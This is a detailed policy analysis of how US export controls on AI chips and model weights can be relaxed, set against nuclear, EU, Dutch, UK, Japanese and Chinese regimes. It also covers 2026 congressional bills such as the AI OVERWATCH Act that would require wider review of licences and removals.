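Officials were already arguing in public about Commerce's control of the process when the rule came out. The dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was suspected of diverting chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and in November 2026 that it took its duties under US export law "extremely seriously".

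Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, according to Shepardson and Chiacu's *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Asked whether Congress should step in, he said the government already had all the powers it needed and only had to use them. RedState's fuller account of the interview, *Lutnick Can't Blame Treasury for Nvidia China Chip Mess* (2026), quotes him as saying Treasury had pushed for the listing "at the deputies level", meaning among the departments' second-ranking officials.

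Bessent was not a neutral witness, since he and Lutnick had competed for the Treasury job and had since disagreed about trade. He also claimed that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision to allow H200 sales.

Anonymous sources told Axios that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025, and that he had held back for fear of escalating the trade war with China, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. UA.News reported that Trump also suggested Lutnick might have delayed for this reason.

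The delay may also have had a less political reason. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the case, according to a joint statement with Commerce summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators sometimes avoid a public listing so as not to alert a suspect. If that was the reason, the other departments evidently didn't find it persuasive. Nvidia already knew of the suspicion and had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked it for sales records.

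BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent's interview. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out. One of the seven was a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and denied ever redirecting controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

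Commerce leads the End-User Review Committee, the interagency committee that decides Entity List cases. BIS stated in the Megaspeed rule that the committee consists of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, plus Treasury "where appropriate".

Bessent's account implies that two of the four permanent members, State and Defense, wanted the listing and that Commerce did not. Energy's position is unknown, and the Trade Representative has no seat. Even if a bare majority were enough, the supporters would have needed a vote from Energy, or from Treasury if it was taking part. They would also have needed the chair to schedule the case for decision, and a chair who dislikes a proposal can be slow to do so. The other departments had a formal role on the committee but still waited for months.

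The Commerce Control List has no such committee, so Commerce can remove an item by writing a rule and adopting it without anyone else's vote. Its control of the drafting had a different effect in the Megaspeed case. There, Commerce could keep the company off the Entity List by doing nothing, and the other departments could see that Commerce wasn't acting.

Nor does Commerce always hold the pen. Three days after Bessent's interview, BIS published a rule that it said his own department had written.

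### The controls that still reach model weights

With 4E091 gone, the unpublished weights of an American model probably fall under no entry on the list, unless an entry describes some other feature of the model. BIS can still regulate them, because the EAR also applies to unlisted American technology. The remaining controls depend on who receives the weights and what they are for.

The Entity List is the simplest example. Megaspeed's entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", which include model weights, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A developer also needs a licence to send weights to a country under a comprehensive embargo, or to anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A model built for a weapon system may belong on the State Department's munitions list instead. Commerce can also write to a developer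 directly, as it did to Anthropic.

The new data-centre control affects models indirectly. Holland & Knight notes that BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company if the data centre's customer is training a model for that company or supplying it with one. A Malaysian firm that rents a large cluster to train a model for a Chinese client would therefore bring the data centre under the control, even though no Chinese company rents anything. But a licence under this rule is for the chips and gives BIS no control over the weights once they exist. BIS can only refuse to let more hardware go to the data centre, or treat the change in how the operator uses it as a violation.

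That leaves some transfers that need no licence. The deleted entry was the only rule that would clearly have stopped an American company from sending the weights of a model trained in the United States to a commercial buyer in China that is not on the Entity List and has no known military purpose. Published weights can still be sent anywhere.

Foreign models have moved further outside American export controls. Under the foreign-product rule of January 2025, a company in France that trained a closed model there on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to China. Now those weights are generally not subject to the EAR. The Entity List and the military-use rules don't apply to them either, because both cover only items under BIS jurisdiction. France's own export rules would decide whether the company could send them.

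## Who must be consulted in other export control regimes

The United States has a stricter rule for exports of civilian nuclear technology. The Energy Department needs the State Department's agreement before it can open another country to general exports of this technology. It must also consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

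None of the foreign regimes compared here has exactly that rule for its dual-use list. The European Union limits what its executive may remove and lets its legislature block a change. Britain and the Netherlands mostly rely on ministers working together. Japan requires the whole Cabinet to make some changes but only one minister to make others. China's commerce ministry must work with other departments, which the law does not name.

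### US nuclear technology

Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids anyone to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad unless an international agreement specifically allows it or the Secretary of Energy authorises it. Before authorising it, the Secretary must determine that the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain State's concurrence, and consult the NRC, Commerce and Defense.

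Under section 57b, the activity is illegal until the Secretary of Energy permits it. If Energy and State can't agree, the control stays. On the Commerce Control List, by contrast, BIS lists what needs a licence and can delete an entry without making any finding about the national interest.

Congress added these conditions in 1978, along with procedural instructions that ECRA lacks. Energy had to set a procedure acceptable to State, Defense, Commerce and the NRC. The procedure had to include deadlines for collecting the other agencies' views, name the officials responsible for meeting them, and provide a way to settle disagreements and hear appeals. These instructions cover requests for authorisation, so they may not apply to a decision to authorise transfers to a whole country. State must concur in both cases, because the Secretary of Energy has to make the same determination.

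The Department of Energy applies the section through Part 810 of its regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Title 10* reproduces. Part 810 provides two kinds of authorisation. A company must apply for a specific authorisation, and the Secretary considers ten factors before granting it, including the recipient country's record on nuclear weapons commitments and whether that country could get similar help elsewhere. A general authorisation covers a whole class of exports, so a company doesn't have to apply before exporting but does report what it has sent.

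Adding a country to the list of generally authorised destinations is therefore the closest thing to a removal. A company still needs a specific authorisation to help any foreign country, including those on the list, with the most dangerous technology, which is used for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or making heavy water.

Energy granted a general authorisation for the Philippines and Singapore in this way in 2025. The United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with the two countries, which took effect in July and December 2024 respectively. On 4 September 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a determination, effective that day, that a general authorisation for both would not be inimical to American interests. The text in the Federal Register records a recommendation from Energy's nuclear security agency, State's concurrence, and consultations with Defense,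 Commerce and the NRC.

The rule that added the two names to the list came out on 24 November. In *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025), the Department of Energy called the change "ministerial" and skipped public comment because comments could not alter a decision already in force. The White House regulatory office did not review the draft because it had classed the rule as not significant. The Department of Defense's involvement did not depend on that review, since the statute had already provided for it.

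Wright's determination covers the consultation in one sentence and does not give the agencies' advice, any doubts they had, or the dates on which Energy asked them. Outsiders can see that Energy claimed to have followed the required steps, but they can't judge how seriously anyone took them. BIS disclosed even less in the H200 rule, where it named no department it had consulted about the policy.

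The legal steps also leave room for politics and judgement. Before 2015, the Department of Energy listed the countries that needed specific authorisations, and all others were open. Its *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) listed the open countries instead. The department left out Thailand because Thailand's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States had expired. Norway's had expired too, but the department included Norway because the two governments were negotiating a renewal.

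A determination dated 13 April 2026 returned Thailand to the list, for a total of 51 destinations (Department of Energy, 2026). Energy presented the decision as part of carrying out President Trump's order to promote nuclear exports, so a president can press for relaxation under this regime too, but here the State Department, whose secretary also answers to the president, must agree to the change.

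Congress cannot veto these decisions under section 57b, but for some transfers it learns beforehand of any disagreement among agencies. A companion section, added in 2015, applies to "covered" foreign countries, in practice Russia and China. If Energy has identified a technology as critical, the Secretary must report to the responsible committees at least 14 days before authorising its transfer to a covered country. The report must state whether any agency that Energy was required to consult objected or asked for conditions. The Secretary may report late only if there is an imminent radiological hazard.

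The same section required the Energy Department to change its regulations so that it consults the Director of National Intelligence before each decision on transferring civil nuclear technology to those countries, and the Director can present the intelligence agencies' view of the risks. The results go into the reports to Congress. ECRA has no similar requirement for removing an item from Commerce's list.

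A court probably has more power to review Energy's nuclear decisions than a BIS rule, but only slightly more. Energy's regulations come under the Administrative Procedure Act, and when an industry group objected that the 2013 draft explained too little, Energy answered in the act's terms and reopened the comment period. But Energy also described the choice between general and specific authorisation as "a matter committed to agency discretion", which is close to the act's wording for decisions that courts may not review.

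A plaintiff would therefore have difficulty challenging the choice of countries, but would have a much stronger case if State had never concurred, because Congress allowed the determination "only" with that concurrence. That requirement is closer to a clear prohibition than ECRA's duty to consult, though the plaintiff would still need standing.

Part 810 has no entry for AI chips. Its definition of technical data includes algorithms and computer codes that can affect the production of nuclear material, so an unpublished AI model built to design reactor fuel might fall within it. A general-purpose model would be much harder to fit within that definition. Part 810 also exempts public information, as 4E091 exempted published weights.

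### The European Union

The main list for the 27 EU countries is Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). The European Commission, the EU's executive, changes it through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power lent to it by the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. This procedure, described on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, as simplified, is simpler than passing a law but slower and more constrained than a BIS rule.

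The most important limit on the Commission's power to change the list is in Article 17. As quoted in a European Commission document, it allows the Commission to amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted. These are mostly decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar groups for missiles, nuclear supplies, and chemical and biological materials. The Commission has no clear power to remove an item from the list while a commitment to control it stands. ECRA places no such limit on BIS.

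The Commission must then consult experts from every member state, but it does not need their consent. EU law lets each government choose its experts, so a defence ministry takes part only if its government chooses someone from that ministry. Under the regulation, the Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts, and their own experts can attend the meetings.

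After adoption, the Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. Either can block the act by objecting, which requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, but neither can amend the text. Objections to list updates are unusual. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, shows that a 2021 update completed the procedure and entered into force.

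The European Commission usually amends Annex I at least once a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The version it adopted in September 2024 followed decisions the four groups had taken in 2023, according to the Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024). An item that the groups agree to remove early in one year might therefore stay on the EU list until late in the next.

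The 2025 update removed some items and added others, and it relied on a broad reading of "commitment". Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on new controls had become difficult. According to the memorandum on the act (European Commission, 2025), the member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted the act on 8 September, and it took effect in mid-November.

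Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, highlighted the new controls on emerging technologies, which covered quantum computers, chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips. The EU describes chips in its own technical terms, so a chip's classification under the US entry 3A090 does not determine whether the EU controls it. Annex I, the EU's control list, seems to have no entry for general-purpose AI model weights comparable to the one BIS deleted.

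If the EU added these items because 27 governments accepted a commitment to control them, the natural way to remove them is for those governments to change the commitment first. Any consultation among trade, foreign and defence ministries takes place in each capital, under national rules, before the Commission starts drafting.

Member states also have their own lists. Article 9 lets a government control items missing from Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. After adopting or amending such a control, the government must notify the Commission and the other member states "without delay", but it doesn't have to ask anyone else in the EU before deleting a national entry.

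Such a deletion can still weaken controls in other member states. Article 10 lets a member state require a licence for an item on another state's published list if it has told the exporter about a worrying use. When the listing state deletes the entry, the other state loses that legal basis and would need another to keep requiring a licence.

EU law, like American law, has stricter consultation rules for individual sales than for removals from control lists. If a company applies for a licence in one country for goods located in another, the first country must consult the second, which has 10 working days to make a binding objection. A government has no comparable duty when it shortens its national list. The Dual-Use Coordination Group, where the Commission and all the member states discuss how the regulation is working, has no vote on removals.

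The EU system differs most from ECRA in judicial review. The EU treaties let a member state, the Parliament or the Council ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission act without showing that the act injured them. The grounds include breaking an "essential procedural requirement". If the Commission skipped the expert consultation, a member state could sue within about two months, an option the US Defense Department lacks against Commerce. Companies and campaign groups must normally show that the act concerns them directly.

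### The Netherlands

The Dutch controls on chip-making equipment are the best-known use of Article 9. They matter because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The minister for foreign trade issued the regulation in 2023, and it took effect that September. The government extended it to older ASML machines in September 2024 and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

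The minister can amend or repeal this regulation without a vote in parliament. EU law requires the Netherlands to notify the Commission and the other member states promptly afterwards. The minister belongs to the foreign ministry, so foreign affairs is already represented in the decision. Defence, economic affairs and the intelligence services can advise, but Article 9 does not mention them, and their role in changing the regulation comes from how the cabinet works.

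Parliament's role is similar. The minister announced the 2023 controls in a letter to the House of Representatives that March, months before issuing them. Dutch ministers regularly inform parliament of such plans, and a majority that disliked one could pass a motion or ultimately force the minister to resign. Parliament can therefore influence a minister who listens, but a motion does not cancel a regulation.

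Dutch administrative courts do not hear direct appeals against general regulations, but the civil courts can rule that the state has acted unlawfully, and they have intervened in export policy. Three campaign groups sued over the export of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, and in February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the government to stop the exports. The Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the government, not the courts, had to reassess the licence, and gave it six weeks to do so. The case concerned a general licence and the laws of war, so it would not easily apply to a regulation on machines. Still, the Dutch courts were free to hear the challenge, whereas Congress barred judicial review in ECRA.

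The regulation covers chipmaking equipment, not finished AI chips or model weights. If the minister lifted it, Chinese factories could make more advanced chips themselves, which over time might matter more than a shipment of H200s.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers change the control lists through statutory instruments, which are rules made under an act of Parliament. The Export Control Act 2002 gives the main power to "the Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any of the senior ministers who hold that title, including those for trade, defence and foreign affairs. In practice the business and trade secretary uses the power. The law treats these ministers as holders of a single office, and the section that creates the power does not require the minister using it to consult the others.

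British ministers consult one another on export controls by habit. The Export Control Joint Unit brings together staff from the trade, foreign and defence ministries. The foreign and defence ministries advise on licence applications, and the trade secretary decides. Under the rules of collective cabinet government, a significant change to the control lists would also normally need the agreement of the ministers concerned. A defence secretary who was not consulted about a removal could complain to the prime minister, but the omission would not breach the Export Control Act 2002.

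An ordinary amending order takes effect unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Such votes hardly ever succeed, and the House of Commons last annulled any statutory instrument in 1979. The 2002 act sets stricter requirements for adding controls, which must serve one of its listed purposes, than for lifting them.

In September 2024 the UK government suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel but exempted parts supplied to the international F-35 programme. The defence secretary had advised that stopping the parts would disrupt the whole fleet and harm international security. Ministers were deciding on licences rather than on the control list, but the case shows that a defence ministry does not always want tighter controls, because its own interests sometimes favour a sale.

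Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged the exemption in the High Court. The judges dismissed the case in June 2025, largely because they thought the decision belonged to ministers and Parliament. Campaigners had more success in 2019, when the Court of Appeal found that the government had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia without properly assessing whether it had previously broken the laws of war. British courts will hear a campaign group's challenge to an export decision and examine how ministers reached it. If the statute sets no procedure for ministers to follow, a group challenging a removal would have to argue that the decision was irrational, which is difficult.

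Britain added controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technologies in April 2024, without waiting for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. These were national entries, so ministers could drop them without breaking an international commitment. Britain, like the EU, seems to have no separate entry for the weights of general AI models.

### Japan

In Japan, a Cabinet order under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act names the kinds of goods and technology that need a licence. For most of them, the order leaves the exact specifications to an ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

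The Cabinet would have to adopt any change that deleted a whole category. By long convention it decides unanimously, and its members include the defence and foreign ministers. Each therefore has a formal veto, which is more than the US Defense Department has over Commerce's list. That veto is limited because a prime minister can dismiss a minister who refuses to agree.

METI's minister could decontrol a product by issuing an ordinance that rewrites its specifications, without a Cabinet vote. This would be the Japanese equivalent of raising the TPP threshold in 3A090. METI used an ordinance in July 2023 to add 23 types of chip-making equipment to the control list, and it could remove them the same way. Other ministries may well have discussed the 2023 change, given its importance for relations with China and the United States, but METI issued the ordinance.

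When Japan relaxed its controls on South Korea in 2023, the ministry, METI, decided the smaller step and the whole Cabinet decided the larger one. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, METI had begun requiring individual licences to export three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. The Cabinet then removed South Korea from the group of countries with the easiest access. After relations improved in 2023, METI lifted the licence requirement in March, and in June the Cabinet approved an order restoring South Korea to the preferred group from 21 July.

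Japan's parliament, the Diet, can change the act but does not approve each order or ordinance. Japan's administrative procedure law calls for a public comment period of at least 30 days on most such rules. METI took comments before the 2019 change for South Korea.

Japanese courts mostly review decisions that affect a particular person, such as the refusal of an export licence. In 1969 a Tokyo court held that the government had unlawfully refused to let exhibitors send goods to a trade fair in China, though it awarded no damages. Removing an item from the control list loosens a general rule and doesn't refuse anyone a licence, so a court would probably dismiss a challenge to it without considering the merits.

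### China

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020. It gives responsibility for export control to departments of the State Council (the civilian government) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces). The Ministry of Commerce is the lead department for dual-use items.

Article 9 requires the responsible departments to draw up and adjust the lists *huitong* ("together with") the "relevant departments", which suggests joint work more than a request for comments. But the article does not name the relevant departments or specify what happens if they disagree. The military therefore has a legal place in the system but no express right to be consulted on each dual-use item. The law is more specific about some stronger measures. For instance, temporary controls on unlisted items need approval from the State Council, or from the State Council and the Central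 Military Commission together.

Public documents rarely show how these departments reach agreement. In November 2025 the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration suspended for about a year a set of controls they had announced the month before, including rules on rare earths. The suspension followed a meeting between Xi and Trump in South Korea; as with the H200, the leaders had settled the matter first. One of the suspended rules had called for case-by-case review of rare earths intended for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. The notices did not mention any view from the military.

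China has also removed entries outright from a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. In December 2023, after a public consultation, two civilian ministries, commerce and science, jointly deleted 34 technologies and added 4, which cut the total from 164 to 134.

The same catalogue covers technology closer to AI models than most Western lists do. Since 2020 it has restricted exports of some technology for recommending content to users and for AI interfaces such as speech recognition. An unpublished Chinese recommendation model could fall under it. Chinese developers have still published the weights of their general-purpose models. China mostly buys advanced AI chips from abroad, and its controls have concentrated on the materials that chipmakers need.

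The National People's Congress can change the law but has no set procedure for objecting to a list. Courts are an even weaker check. An applicant who is refused a licence under the Export Control Law can ask for an administrative review, but the outcome is final. China's general law on suing the government also bars courts from hearing direct challenges to rules of general application, including a change to the list.

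The table shows the legal position. Its third and fourth columns leave out customary consultation, such as through the British joint unit.

| Regime | Who can remove or relax | Whom the law requires them to ask | Is agreement needed? | Legislature | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear technology | Secretary of Energy | State, Defense, Commerce, NRC; also intelligence for Russia and China | Yes, State's | Advance report for some transfers to Russia and China; no veto | Possible, but Energy claims wide discretion |
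| EU common list | Commission, in line with member states' commitments | Experts from every member state | No | Parliament or Council can block | Yes; member states can sue without showing injury |
| Dutch equipment controls | Minister for foreign trade | Nobody under Article 9; notice to the EU afterwards | No | Can press the minister; no formal veto | Civil courts, or through a licence case |
| UK lists | A Secretary of State, in practice for trade | Nobody under the main power | No | Either House can annul an ordinary order | Yes, but with little procedure to enforce |
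| Japan | Cabinet for categories; METI for specifications | The public, in most cases | Yes, the Cabinet's, for categories only | Can change the act; no vote on each order | Mainly refusals of licences |
| China, dual-use list | Ministry of Commerce | Unnamed "relevant departments" | Unclear; the law calls for joint work | Can change the law; no set objection procedure | No direct challenge to the list |

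## Should removal require other agencies' agreement? Bills in Congress and the arguments

None of the main chip bills in Congress would let another department veto removals from the Commerce Control List the way State can veto transfers of civilian nuclear technology. The most important bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would instead write the licence requirement for chips going to China into law. Nvidia would then still need a licence to sell an H200 in Shanghai even if BIS deleted 3A090 from the list.

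The act is close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence authorization act, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The leaders had not yet published the text, but people familiar with it said it differed little from earlier versions. Both houses still had to vote.

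### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Brian Mast introduced the act in the House in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 the next month, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in April.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) defines a "covered integrated circuit" as one that falls under 3A090 or a related entry, or that meets performance thresholds in the bill itself. These thresholds include a TPP of 4,800 and closely follow those in 3A090. The bill also covers chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which would include the H20, a chip BIS had to control by letter. The bill fixes the method for calculating TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not change the bill's scope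 by rewriting the formula.

If BIS deleted 3A090, the first half of that definition would lose most of its meaning, but the second half would still cover the H200. BIS would have to require a licence for any sale to a company in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or parent is in one of those countries. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The bill bars BIS from meeting the requirement with a "general license", which presumably rules out a broad licence exception too.

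Deleting 3A090 would still have large effects elsewhere. Exporters could send advanced chips without a licence to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia or Vietnam. The November 2026 limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies would have nothing left to apply to, because they cover chips in the 3A090 family. However, Eastland reports that the final act has its own provisions on remote access. Exporters could probably also send separately sold high-bandwidth memory without a licence, even to China, because the bill's performance figures apply only to chips with processing units.

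The bill also has an enforcement gap. It orders the Under Secretary of Commerce to require a licence, but does not directly forbid companies to export without one. If BIS deleted 3A090 without replacing it with another requirement, BIS would be breaking the law, but companies that exported without a licence might not be. A judge would find BIS's breach much clearer than a failure to consult other agencies. But the new section would be part of ECRA, so the same limits on judicial review would probably apply.

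### Votes, notices and a temporary ban

The Senate bill would require an interagency vote only when BIS wants to change the bill's performance figures. The Operating Committee, which now handles disputed licences, would have to approve the change by majority vote. Commerce would also have to consult two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand and update a national AI strategy with the other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. BIS could not change the figures until two years after the government first submitted that strategy. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the strategy took six months, the first change could come in mid-2029.

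The vote would cover only the figures in the statute, so BIS could still delete its own entry, 3A090, without one. Doing so would not lift the restrictions on exporting the H200 to China, because the statutory figures would still apply.

Commerce would have to send the two committees each proposed individual licence 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in late summer. It would also have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern. Commerce could hardly certify this without asking the intelligence agencies. It would also have had trouble certifying it for Tencent and Alibaba, which were on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies when the licence records came out.

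Mast's version, filed in June as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adds a way for Congress to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. This would rarely work. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution, so both houses would have less than three weeks to pass it. They would then need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed all three.

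Both texts ban the most powerful chips from going to countries of concern. A chip counts as "restricted" if it has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of just under 20. That puts it below the TPP limit of 21,000 and the density limit of 21, so it could still qualify for a licence, unlike Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

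The ban is open-ended in the April bill. Negotiators then reduced it from two years to 18 months, according to a July press report that Banks posted on his website as *Tech* (2026). *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) summarises the later version, listing the 18-month ban, the licence requirement and the certifications to Congress. It does not mention the vote on performance figures, so the only provision on interagency voting may not be in the final act.

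### The other bills

The GAIN AI Act would have required companies seeking to sell advanced chips to a country of concern to certify that they had offered them to Americans first and, as Mondaq reported, that no American orders were waiting. The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Microsoft supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that the final bill left it out, after what Lawfare described as lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Banks says that BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the Act's core principles. That rule protects American supply, but BIS can repeal it.

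The Chip Security Act would help officials enforce the controls by making Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered by the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, would require Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy when it assesses possible methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Tracking would not stop BIS from deleting 3A090. But if chips could go to Malaysia without a licence while sales to China still needed one, tracking might become the main way to catch illegal shipments from Malaysia to China.

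The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give Commerce more discretion. Kasanmascheff reports that it would let the department require licenses for remote use of controlled equipment if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would not have to use this power, and the bill would not restrict removals from the control lists.

Two other proposals would limit the executive more. The SAFE Chips Act would extend existing restrictions for more than two years, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A bill by Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi would ban advanced chip exports to China unless Congress passed a resolution approving each shipment, according to a summary on the legislative site Congress.wiki. Commerce would first have to complete a review involving national security agencies.

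| Bill | What triggers it | Who must be told or agree | Wait | If BIS deletes 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, April 2026 text | A licence for a country of concern | Two committees receive notice | 30 or 60 days | China sales still need a licence; many other sales do not |
| Same text, threshold changes | A change to the bill's performance figures | Operating Committee majority | 30 days, and none possible for about two years | The bill's figures stay in force |
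| GAIN AI Act (dropped in 2025) | A licence application for a country of concern | American customers get first refusal | Time for them to respond | The licence duty survives unless it depends on 3A090 |
| Chip Security Act | Export of an advanced chip | State, Defense and Energy advise on tracking | None for removals | Does not prevent the deletion |
| Remote Access Security Act | A Commerce finding of serious risk | Commerce decides | None for removals | Does not prevent the deletion |
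| Krishnamoorthi bill | Any advanced chip sale to China | Commerce approves after review; Congress and the President enact a resolution | Until the resolution becomes law | The ban probably remains |

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers chips and products that contain them, but not model weights. It would not restore 4E091 or require anyone to review a future decision about weights.

### Who knows enough to decide

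Supporters of outside review cite AI's military importance. Banks argues that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority". Connor Pfeiffer of FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a harder line on China, backed the House bill because it "gives Congress the ability to review proposed licenses". The group compares this to the review of arms sales that Congress has conducted since 1976.

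The same reasoning applies to removals. Commerce's staff understand chips and exporters, but Defense knows how its own systems use similar chips, and the intelligence agencies may know which Chinese buyers work for China's military. A removal affects every later buyer, so a mistake about who will use the chips matters more than it would for a single licence.

Consulting the departments does not guarantee that this knowledge will inform the decision. In 1995, Energy took part in raising the computer threshold, but its own laboratories' findings about weapons design went unused. Requiring the departments to answer specific questions in writing would address that problem better than giving them a vote. Their expertise also does not justify a veto, because Defense can explain how China might use a chip without making the final decision on whether to sell it.

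### Lobbying and trade bargains

Mast and Banks also want to reduce the industry's influence. When critics attacked the House bill in January 2026, Mast called their case "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points to sell chips to China". At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act.

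It is harder for a company to persuade four departments than to persuade Commerce alone. Defense buys chips but does not count export sales as a success, and its officials deal with different companies and problems than Commerce's do. But the industry can lobby any part of the government, and it defeated the GAIN AI Act in Congress with the White House's help. Adding reviewers reduces the risk that one department gets too close to an exporter, but does little if the exporter has already persuaded the President.

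Trade bargaining is harder to guard against, as the suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule in 2025 shows. On 29 September, the rule extended the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to any company they owned by half or more, to stop restricted Chinese companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and the White House published the terms of their truce on 1 November. China would suspend its new rare earth controls, and the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November.

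The rule had been in force for six weeks when it was suspended. The White House said the suspension was part of a trade, which is the obvious explanation, since nothing about the subsidiaries had changed. BIS later extended the suspension to January 2027. In the meantime, subsidiaries that the rule would have covered could buy many American goods without the licences it required, unless another restriction applied to them.

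This is good evidence that the government will trade away export controls in negotiations, even controls it has only just justified on national security grounds. It is weaker evidence that interagency review would have stopped the deal. The President made the deal, and the Defense Department might have supported it, because missiles and fighter jets contain rare earth magnets. If an assessment had been required, the President would at least have known what the country was giving up, and the negotiators could have said that they were unable to concede the rule overnight, which can be useful in a negotiation.

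The suspension concerned buyers, not items on the Commerce Control List. A duty that applied only to removals would not have covered it.

### An export is hard to undo

If BIS removes a chip from the control list and later reverses the decision, it can control new sales but cannot recover chips already exported. Delaying a removal that turns out to be safe usually postpones exports by a few weeks. At the rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, a 30-day wait would postpone about $800 million in sales. Some buyers might go elsewhere in the meantime, but most of those sales would probably still happen.

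This argument supports a short wait much better than a long one. A chip can lose most of its commercial value in two years, and a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's processors may not return. The argument is stronger for model weights, yet BIS's rule deleting 4E091 took effect three days after its release.

### Speed and old thresholds

Opponents of tighter rules worry that technology will move faster than the law, and the AI OVERWATCH Act illustrates the problem. The April text would bar sales to China of a data-centre chip with a TPP of only 4,800 if it first went on sale after 1 January 2026. The H200 has more than three times that TPP but could still qualify for a licence because it is older. The lower limit for new chips is presumably meant to keep Nvidia from designing chips for China just below the higher one. BIS could fix this mismatch within weeks through an ordinary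 rule, but under the bill it would have to wait for the strategy, two more years and the committee's vote.

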